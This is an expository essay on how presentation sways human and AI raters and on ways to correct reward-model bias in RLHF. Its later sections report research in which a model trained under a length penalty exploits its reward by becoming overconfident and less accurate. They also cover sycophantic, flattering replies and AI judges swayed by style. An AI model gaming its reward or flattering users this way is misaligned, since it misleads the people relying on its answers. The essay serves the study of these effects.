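| Familiarity | Only as ease of reading | Often | Often | More typical answers get higher ratings | Easily | Plausible | Weak |
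| Proposer identity | Not if names are hidden | Yes, between companies | Often | Little | Hardly | Unlikely | Fairly strong, from how voting works |
| Visible popularity | Not if votes are private | Not in private votes | Often | Little | No | Very unlikely, except in public votes | Fairly strong, from how voting works |

The effect of confidence carries over most clearly. People believe an answer more when it sounds sure, and someone who chose it for that reason would presumably change their mind on learning it was wrong. *Relying on the Unreliable* found that models trained with RLHF used more expressions of certainty than of doubt, while versions without RLHF did the opposite. The main gap in the evidence is that the best experiment measured how much people believed answers, not which ones they chose.

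Jargon shows that a reward model can favour a habit that raters usually reject.

The conclusion about gain and loss framing rests mostly on reasoning. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, recall the classic finding that people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate. Two AI answers about an operation could differ in this way, but a rater who sees both can notice that the figures are equivalent, and most questions to a chatbot don't involve such figures.

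### Padding seen alone and side by side

Padding made product ideas seem slightly more creative in Kornish and Jones's experiments. But when Bharadwaj and colleagues asked people to compare two versions of an AI answer, people chose the shorter one about two thirds of the time. One possible reason for the difference is that people judge things differently when they see them together.

Hsee (1998) asked students how much they would pay for ice cream on a beach. One vendor put 7 ounces in a 5-ounce cup, so that it overflowed, and another put 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup. Among students who saw only one serving, those shown the overflowing cup valued it more, although it held less ice cream. Students who saw both preferred the larger serving. Cup size works like presentation because it changes how generous the same amount of ice cream looks.

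*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) explains such results with the evaluability hypothesis. When people see one option alone, they rely on features they can judge without a comparison. Features that are hard to judge alone count for more when people can compare options.

A test used two CD players. One held 20 discs, and the other held only 5 but had less distortion, so it sounded better. The table shows the average price people were willing to pay.

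| What people knew and saw | 20 discs, more distortion | 5 discs, less distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion figures only, one player | $256 | $212 |
| Distortion figures only, both players | $204 | $228 |
| Also the usual range of distortion, one player | $177 | $222 |
| Also the usual range of distortion, both players | $186 | $222 |

Few people know whether 0.01% distortion is good, so those who saw only one player judged it by the number of discs it held. Once people knew the usual range of distortion, they valued the better-sounding player more, even without seeing the other one.

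Padding fits this explanation quite well. People who see both versions of an answer can notice that the longer one adds nothing, but those who see only the padded version have to work that out from the text. The six people who saw both versions of Kornish and Jones's ideas noticed little difference between them. The readers who gave padded conference reviews higher scores had each seen only one version.

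However, this doesn't mean that comparison protects preference data in general. Kornish and Jones's raters also compared ideas and probably noticed which ones were longer, but they could not see a shorter version of the same idea. Ordinary preference data has the same limitation, because the two answers usually differ in content. A rater can see at once that one answer is longer, but finding out whether the extra paragraphs are useful takes work.

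Comparison may even make length more influential. Few people know whether 300 words is long for an answer about leaf pigments, but they can easily see that it is twice as long as the answer beside it. Comparison doesn't help people judge accuracy in the same way. Shoppers comparing distortion figures know that lower is better, but a layperson comparing two conflicting answers about tax law learns only that at least one is wrong.

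#### Ratings and choices for AI answers

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people score AI answers from 1 to 7 and also choose between the same answers in pairs. The scores and choices agreed for only about 41% of 500 pairs. In most of the disagreements, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The methods produced opposite winners in just 14% of pairs. People also disagree when they all use the same method. One person's choice matched the majority of three others about 63% of the time, counting half a match when only one side called a tie.

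Preferred and rejected answers had about the same average length in these human choices. But the researchers had limited every answer to 128 tokens, so there was little room for a length effect.

It is unclear whether comparing answers makes people more careful about facts. Bansal and colleagues write that people gave dense answers higher scores but looked for accuracy when they compared answers. But in one of their examples, a dense answer won the comparison and got a poor score. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024), people cited accuracy when they compared answers to different instructions, but did not emphasise it when they compared answers to the same instruction. Raters' reasons therefore seem to depend both on whether they compare answers and on whether those answers respond to the same instruction.

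Presentation sways AI judges more when they compare two answers than when they score each one separately. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues had a model rewrite the losing answer in a pair to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. Four open models then judged the pair again. The rewritten answer won in about 35% of cases when the judges compared the answers directly, but in only 9% when they scored them separately.

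Some of those reversals may have been deserved, because the model that rewrote the losing answers could have improved them in other ways. Scoring answers separately also produces many ties. In another test, both answers followed the formatting instructions equally well. The judges gave them identical scores 85 to 93% of the time but declared a tie in only 2 to 7% of direct comparisons. Ties were correct there, but a method that produces so many could also miss real differences. These results should not be applied directly to people.

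#### The question and the workload

The two padding experiments also asked different questions. In Kornish and Jones's experiment, padding raised creativity ratings but not purchase intent. Asking people which answer they prefer is probably closer to asking whether they would buy something than to asking how creative it is. If so, the results differ much less than they seem to, because padding raised neither purchase intent nor preference.

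Bharadwaj and colleagues also discouraged inattention by limiting each person to three pairs per study and warning that they would reject work without a detailed justification. Someone who has to give a written reason may find it hard to defend choosing the repetitive version. The number of texts probably matters less, since it made little difference to how padding affected judgments of product ideas.

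The same instructions told people to attend closely to the answers' content and formatting, which may have inflated their strong preference for lists. To separate these explanations, researchers could show some people the padded answers one at a time and others the same answers in pairs, keeping the question and the pay the same.

### Familiar wording and unusual ideas

People's liking for text that is easy to take in may also lead raters to favour familiar wording. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the resulting preference typicality bias. They measure how typical an answer is by the probability that a language model without preference training gives it, and describe its reward as

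reward = true usefulness + alpha × ln(probability of the answer) + noise.

If alpha is above zero, the more typical of two equally useful answers gets the higher reward. Alpha was estimated from 6,874 pairs of answers, taken from a dataset in which people had rated each answer for correctness and helpfulness. Both answers in a pair had the same correctness rating. Alpha was clearly positive, and an answer one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair had about a 59% chance of being rated more helpful.

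In one of the other datasets they checked, people choosing between summaries preferred the more typical one 52 to 56% of the time, depending on which language model measured typicality.

Typicality is harder to isolate than length because garbled sentences and irrelevant remarks are improbable too, and people have good reason to mark them down. Two answers with the same correctness rating can differ in clarity or completeness, so alpha probably includes some real quality, much as a simple regression on length gives d + r. A cleaner test would show people the same content in conventional and unusual wording.

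Training could exploit even a small typicality bias. Combining this reward with the formula for RLHF's optimum gives

trained probability is proportional to starting probability^(1 + alpha / beta) × exp(true usefulness / beta).

If alpha equals beta, the exponent is 2, and two equally useful answers that start at 60% and 40% end at 69% and 31%. The alpha estimated from ratings can't go directly into this formula, because Zhang and colleagues estimated it from the average probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. Fine-tuning also doesn't always narrow what a model writes. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models' answers are too varied, depending on the model and the data.

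AI judges seem to share the preference for familiar text. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that they favoured answers from their own family of models, even after it accounted for quality, style and length. This advantage shrank by 61% once the analysis included how probable the text was according to each judge. Developers who replace human raters with AI judges may therefore keep this bias, or strengthen it. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) points out that improbable text isn't necessarily bad, because people don't usually write the text a language model rates most probable.

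#### Novel grant proposals

Grant reviewers may be wary of the unfamiliar too. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in a real grant competition at an American medical school. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 short proposals, randomly assigned from a pool of 150, without knowing who had written them. Highly novel proposals scored lower, and the most novel fifth accounted for most of this effect. Among the least novel proposals, slightly more novel ones tended to score higher.

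Boudreau and colleagues controlled for the topic, the author's publications and the proposal's length, but they could not vary novelty by itself. They accept that very novel ideas may have worse prospects on average, in which case the reviewers were right to mark them down.

Boudreau and colleagues also found that reviewers whose own work was closest to a proposal gave it about one point less out of ten than the most distant reviewers did, which does not fit a general liking for the familiar. They had assigned proposals at random, so this is good evidence that the reviewers' closeness to the subject caused the lower scores. They think specialists see more problems. Knowing a subject can therefore make people stricter, even if unfamiliar ideas also make them uneasy.

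The grant result concerns the novelty of ideas, which is a matter of substance, but the typicality of an AI answer depends on both its ideas and its wording. A language model gives a low probability to an odd phrase as well as to an original plot. A rater who prefers a familiar joke may just find it funnier and would stand by that choice. The choice is contaminated only if the rater mistook ease of reading for something else, such as accuracy, and would change the choice after learning of the mistake.

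### Names and popularity

A crowdfunding page shows who is asking and how much other people have given. The State University of New York describes an experiment, led by the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt, in which researchers contributed to 100 of 200 new Kickstarter projects that had no funding yet. According to *Success breeds success with crowdfunding*, 70% of the projects they supported went on to receive donations from other people, compared with 39% of the rest. Because the researchers decided which projects to support, differences in project quality are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

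*Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014) reports that doubling initial funding did not double later success. A later experiment with online petitions, *Success breeds success in collective political behavior*, found that extra signatures attracted more signatures, but that the effect was small.

This effect should largely disappear when people rate AI answers in private. Someone choosing between two answers on Arena can't see which one other people liked, and a language model can't raise its score by writing as if it had many backers. However, some preference datasets use votes on Reddit comments. Reddit usually shows popular comments first, so early votes can attract later ones. A reward model trained on such data may therefore give high scores to answers that resemble lucky comments rather than good ones.

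Hiding names also protects against most effects of identity. *Crowdfunding scientific research* (Sauermann, Franzoni and Shafi, 2019) examined over 700 campaigns and found that students and junior researchers were more likely to succeed than senior scientists. Donors may have wanted to help beginners, but beginners may also have asked for less money. Voters who don't know which model wrote an answer can't act on such sympathies.

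Writing style can hint at who wrote something even when names are hidden. At the Gates Foundation, removing applicants' names did not close the gap between men's and women's scores, because their wording differed. Regular users of a chatbot may similarly recognise its tone. People who click a thumbs-up button know which company's product they are using, but they know this for every reply they rate there, so the brand does little to favour one reply over another.

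### Where the comparison breaks down

Contamination is easier to measure and reduce in AI answers than in proposals, because an answer is often easier to check than a promise about the future. For example, a rater with ten minutes and a search engine could find out that the claim that an autumn hormone colours the leaves is false.

Polish in a proposal can be a sign of a careful founder, but a language model writes fluently whether its facts are right or wrong, so a rater who treats fluency as a sign of care will often be misled. Presentation could sway judgments equally in both settings and still cause worse choices among AI answers.

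Backers spend their own money, while paid raters usually earn the same whether they choose well or badly. Contest raters are more like paid raters in this respect, although backers who pledge small sums may not investigate much either.

People who ask their own questions know what they wanted, which helps them judge whether an answer is relevant. A backer has no such request to compare a pitch with, and a paid rater may have to guess what somebody else meant. But people who ask their own questions may be more open to flattery, and studies of proposals offer little evidence about this.

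### When presentation is part of the answer

There is a strong case for treating readable formatting and a suitable tone as part of an answer's quality. An answer that people can't follow is less useful to them even if every fact in it is correct. For example, someone setting up a router needs to find the next step quickly, and someone who has just lost a parent may want kindness more than information.

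No style is neutral, either. A developer who removes lists has to use some other style, such as paragraphs. If most people prefer lists after reading both versions, it is hard to see why the developer's taste should override theirs. People also mean different things by "helpful". Ghafouri and colleagues note that one rater may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. A warm tone is much of what the rater who values emotional support is judging.

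Contamination counts only the choices that presentation caused and that raters wouldn't stand by after learning the substance. Suppose 100 people compare a correct answer with a wrong one. If both are plain paragraphs, 40 choose the wrong answer. If the wrong answer has neat headings, 60 choose it, so the presentation effect is 20 people. If 5 of those 20 would still choose it after learning the facts, because they found it easier to use, contamination is 15 people. The original 40 also made a mistake, but they aren't counted because the headings didn't cause it.

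If both answers are correct and equally complete, the headings might still lead 20 people to choose the answer that has them. All 20 would stand by their choice, so contamination would be zero. A regression on the recorded votes would estimate the same effect for the headings in both cases.

Checking raters' consistency can't replace this test. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a genuine preference should stay the same over time and across equivalent wordings. In two datasets, removing the least consistent raters changed the majority judgment about harm for 18.6% of prompts, although removing other raters might also change some close majorities. Their checks can identify careless or unstable ratings, but a rater might consistently choose the more confident answer and still regret it on learning that it was false. Someone who wavers between a list and a paragraph may also have no regrets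 about either choice.

The definition also leaves out some problems. If a person knowingly prefers a flattering reply, that preference is uncontaminated even if the flattery harms them. Developers may have good reasons not to train on such a preference, but they would need a different argument from the one against misleading polish.

How people learn the substance can also matter, because a rater sees two answers while most users see only one. Differences that seem important side by side may hardly affect someone who never sees the alternative, just as a buyer who pays extra for audio equipment with lower distortion may never hear the difference at home. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, notes that experiments comparing these two ways of judging don't settle whether either is reliable. Telling raters the facts would show whether they had misunderstood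 an answer, but they might still prefer one format in a comparison and another in daily use.

Raters can all have good reason to prefer numbered steps in a recipe without wanting them in a letter of condolence. If a reward model gives numbered lists the same bonus everywhere, the AI can learn a habit that none of the raters wanted.

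## Attempts to remove the effect of presentation

The easiest remedy is to tell raters to ignore presentation. *Good idea! Or, good presentation?* (2018) examines a product design class where reviewers rated 613 ideas over four years, presented as spoken pitches, drawings or prototypes. The reviewers were explicitly told to judge the quality of the presentation separately from the quality of the concept, but the two ratings still had a very strong positive correlation for every kind of presentation and in every phase of the design process.

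The instructions may have failed, but the correlation could also arise because better ideas are easier to present well. Someone who hasn't worked out how a folding chair locks will probably draw the lock vaguely. Even reviewers who followed the instructions perfectly would then give the same ideas high marks for both concept and presentation. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to show reviewers the same chair in a good drawing and a poor one. Until then, a contest organiser who subtracts the presentation score from the concept score risks subtracting real quality too.

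### Making the texts more alike

An organiser can instead remove length as a cue, by fixing the length of descriptions or by showing each rater only ideas of similar length. For Kornish and Jones's frosting ideas, length was almost unrelated to creativity ratings when each rater saw ideas of similar length. But a tight length limit also removes substance, and any length limit leaves other features free to vary. Grant applicants mostly write to page limits, and the length of their applications had little to do with funding, but their use of promotional adjectives was related to it.

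A standard template can remove more of the differences in presentation. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, all with the same sections for the problem, research questions, deliverable and approach. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5 using a shared rubric, with four scoring each proposal. When one researcher preferred one of two proposals written for the same question, other researchers agreed only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement might have been lower without the template, but the template didn't make the judgments reliable.

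The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. When a researcher was strongly confident in a judgment after the discussion, researchers from the other pair agreed with it 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues credit the combination of discussion and confidence. Discussion alone does not seem to have helped, because agreement across all revised judgments was 49%. The 68% comes from only 65 comparisons, and confident researchers may have been judging easier cases.

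The recorded discussions suggest that clearer writing could prevent some disagreements. In 17% of disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 6% both found the text confusing. More came from different expectations about how well a technique would work (23%) and different views of what makes a proposal valuable (21%).

### Subtracting the effect of length

AI developers can also leave the ratings unchanged and correct the scores afterwards. Arena's style control does this for its rankings, and similar corrections exist for reward models. The simplest subtracts a fixed penalty for each character in the response. A more elaborate one fits a curve that predicts the reward from length alone, then subtracts that prediction from the reward.

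Shinoda and colleagues compared both with their own method. They identified neurons in the reward model whose activity rose or fell with length, paragraph breaks, bold type, exclamation marks or words shared with the question, and fixed them at their median values. These neurons made up less than 2% of the total. The table shows how often one reward model picked the better answer on a standard test. The better answer is the more styled one in the easy pairs and the plainer one in the hard pairs.

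| Correction | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed penalty for length | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Fitted curve subtracted | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Neurons fixed | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Subtracting the fitted curve turned a bias toward styled answers into a bias toward plain ones, with no overall gain. A curve fitted to ordinary answers captures d + r, so subtracting it also removes the credit that longer answers deserve for being better. Shinoda and colleagues present their method as a way to avoid this trade-off, but for this reward model it did so mainly by changing very little. The method did reverse the verdict on the autumn leaves, where the implied chance that the false answer is preferred fell from 50.4% to 48.4%.

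### Teaching a reward model to dislike padding

Another approach is to add training examples in which the padded answer loses. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this counterfactual data augmentation. They searched the Skywork collection for pairs in which neither answer had the feature they wanted to correct, such as jargon. GPT-4o then rewrote the losing answer to add jargon, and the rewritten answer was paired with the original winner, which was still marked as better. They mixed these pairs with examples from Arena to keep the training data from becoming too unusual, and trained the reward models further on the mixture.

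Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 32.5% of cases, down from 39.4%. The gap between how often the models and people chose the version with more of a feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Accuracy on a general test of reward models hardly changed. The results varied greatly by feature.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, in percentage points |
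|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Agreement with the user | +3.8 |
| List structure | +4.7 |

The method trains a reward model to give lower scores to responses with a certain feature, whether or not people like that feature. That works for jargon, which people usually rejected. But people liked lists, and the reward models already matched that preference, so the new examples could only move the models away from human preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues likewise describe the two increases as overcorrection. A developer who measured people's preferences first could leave lists out of the new examples.

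The remaining 32.5% may be close to the best possible result, because people's own choices were so mixed. But the improvement might not fully carry over to other text, since GPT-4o rewrote the answers for both the training pairs and the test. The new pairs may also be inefficient, because the losing answer was already worse before GPT-4o added jargon. A reward model that could detect the difference in quality would rank the pair correctly without learning anything about jargon.

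#### Editing the finished model

A method from 2026 needs no retraining of the reward model. A typical reward model turns an answer into a long list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, change only these final weights. They first train a small network to recognise features such as length and confidence in the list of numbers. For each feature, they then find the direction in which the numbers tend to move as the feature increases, and reduce the weights along it:

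new weights = old weights − strength × (old weights · direction) / (direction · direction) × direction

The dot means multiplying two lists item by item and adding up the products. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model uses only two numbers, completeness and word count, with weights of 3 and 1. Longer answers also tend to be more complete, so the direction for length is (1, 2). The dot product of the weights and the direction is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5, and that of the direction with itself is 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, so at full strength the new weights are 3 − 1 = 2 and 1 − 2 = −1. An answer that grows in the usual way, by 1 in completeness and 2 in words, used to gain 5 points and now gains nothing. Pure padding now loses points, but the edit has also removed the reward for the completeness that usually comes with length.

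Liu and colleagues limit this damage by choosing a strength that lowers accuracy only slightly on ordinary preference data. Their method selects the features that most affect the scores for each new set of answers, without needing to know which answers people preferred. Across five reward models, average accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on hard pairs of the kind Shinoda and colleagues used. On Arena pairs in which style conflicts with the voters' choice, it rose from about 33% to 51%.

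That second gain is large, but 51% is about as good as guessing. Scores on both tests also rise with any shift away from style, even an excessive one, as the fitted curve's 80% on hard pairs shows. More reassuringly, when Liu and colleagues used an edited reward model to select answers and to train language models, Claude Sonnet 5 judged the results to have less padding and flattery and about the same quality.

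### When a bias moves instead of disappearing

A model trained with a corrected reward will look for other ways to score highly. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this with a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and a recent reward model. They changed the reward to

reward model's score − lambda × (number of tokens / 100)

and trained with lambda at 0, 4 and 8, four times each. At the highest setting, an extra hundred tokens cost eight points.

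| Measure | No penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident, its confidence became less informative, and it got far fewer open questions right. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who tested only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the correction worked. Training without the penalty left confidence and open-question accuracy at their original levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused these problems.

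Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, where correcting one bias pushes the model toward another. They explain the confidence by noting that hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it, and that reward models already tend to favour answers that sound certain. This doesn't fully explain why the model also gave fewer correct answers. Perhaps short answers left less room for working out the correct one. The experiment used one small model and one reward model, so the damage could be much larger or smaller with others.

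Flattery did not clearly change in this experiment, but it could in others, because a reward for brevity might favour flattering replies. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. The replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest.

#### Why a fixed test cannot detect this

Developers usually check a correction by giving the reward model a fixed set of answers written in advance. In an invented example, a language model can answer a question in three ways. Two of the answers are careful and equally good, and the third is overconfident and often wrong. The developers remove the reward model's half-point bias toward length.

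| Answer | Original score | Score after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Long and careful | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Short and careful | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Short and overconfident | 3.8 | 3.8 |

The correction looks perfect on a test set of only careful answers, because long and short answers now get the same score. The effect on training depends on the language model. One that almost never writes overconfident answers will keep writing careful ones of both lengths. Another might start with 45% long, careful answers, 45% short, careful ones, and 10% overconfident ones. According to the formula for RLHF's optimum, with beta at 0.05, training this model with the uncorrected reward would lead it to write long, careful answers more than 99% of the time. With the corrected reward, it would write overconfident answers 98% of the time. The reward model already gave extra reward for confidence before the correction,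 but the bonus for length kept this from affecting the result.

Adding overconfident answers to the test would reveal that preference, but not which of the two language models a developer has. Lamparth and colleagues prove this more generally. They construct cases that differ only in the language model's starting habits, while the reward model, the correction and the fixed test stay the same. In one case the correction succeeds. In another it improves the answers overall but increases a second bias, in a third it only moves the bias, and in a fourth it removes something useful. No score calculated from the fixed test can distinguish these cases, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer in it.

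They also retested two published corrections, including the fitted curve that did poorly in Shinoda and colleagues' comparison. On one set of questions, the curve reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length across five reward models from 0.32 to 0.04. That figure pools answers to all the questions, but a model chooses between answers to the same question. Among those, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger link with length than before, regardless of direction.

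#### What to measure instead

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing the corrected reward model in use before concluding that the correction worked. Developers can briefly train a language model with the reward model, or have a language model write many answers and keep the one the reward model scores highest. They should then check whether the resulting answers are better than those obtained the same way with the original reward model, and whether other habits have changed, including at least length, confidence and flattery. They should repeat the test with at least two language models from different families, and report whether the correction changed the overall scale of the rewards, since that affects how strongly training changes the language model.

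Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods, and none had enough reported evidence to show that it removed a bias without creating another problem. Five made answers worse in at least one setting, two of them only in the new tests. Twelve others improved the model's answers, but their developers measured too few other habits to rule out a new bias. The remaining 13 had no measure of answer quality after training or selection. None of the developers measured confidence at that stage, even though it was the habit that grew in the experiment. Many of these methods may work well, but even the recommended tests can only rule out changes in the habits they measure, and they could miss a change that leaves the average the same.

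### Replacing people with AI judges

AI judges don't get tired and cost little, but they respond to presentation too. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) took 600 scientific ideas from machine learning conference papers and had an AI model write 15 versions of each. Some versions changed only the style, for instance by adding grand visions, certainty or claims of novelty. Others removed the supporting substance, added a logical flaw or added useful content, and some combined a weak idea with an impressive style.

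The table gives averages for four general-purpose models, with and without summaries of related papers to consult. The first results column shows the average difference in score between a restyled idea and a simple paraphrase. The second shows how often the judge scored the version with better substance higher. The third shows how often it scored a plain, sound idea above a weak one written in an impressive style.

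| How the AI judged | Effect of style on score | Recognised better substance | Chose sound idea over dressed-up weak one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special help | 0.57 | 50% | 55% |
| Told to consider the influence of style | 0.58 | 55% | 57% |
| Given another AI model's notes on the style | 1.00 | 56% | 85% |
| Given notes from a trained style detector | 0.50 | 76% | 90% |

The 50% is slightly better than guessing, because ties counted as failures. But ties are a serious weakness in a judge that has to choose between ideas. One model built specifically to review papers was almost unaffected by style when it had a fixed set of related papers to consult, but only because it could hardly tell any of the versions apart.

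Some sensitivity to style was also legitimate, since the judges' clarity scores changed most and clarity is partly a matter of presentation. Their feasibility scores changed next most, which is harder to defend. People who checked a sample of the rewrites found that about 93% preserved the substance, so differences in content probably explain only a small part of the effect.

Telling the AI judges to consider style worked about as poorly on average as telling the design reviewers to ignore it, but it had opposite effects on different judges. Without related papers to consult, the smallest judge recognised better substance less often after the instruction (77%, down from 86%), while a larger one from the same family recognised it more often (76%, up from 51%). Notes from another AI model made judges much better at rejecting weak ideas that were presented well, but nearly doubled the effect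 of style, apparently because the judges overcorrected.

The trained detector did best. It identifies a text's style and produces notes on how the judge should allow for it. Ji and colleagues trained it so that a judge using these notes would score ideas much as it would with ideal notes. Rankings still shifted when only the style changed, and a detector trained on known styles might miss a new one. The judges were also much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

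#### Judging research proposals

Stronger models were tested on the TASTE proposals, which vary less in style. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points higher than the other. They estimate that other researchers would agree with those choices 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most of the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

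Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right. The rubric told judges not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did so anyway in their explanations for the 18 pairs. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Eighteen pairs is a small sample, but hiding the question seems to have worked better than telling the models to ignore how well a proposal answered it.

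Models also changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order. Averaging the estimates from both orders balances out the effect of order, and developers can do this cheaply with an AI judge.

Baig and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way. The human standard is also imperfect. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals before their discussions, or six minutes each.
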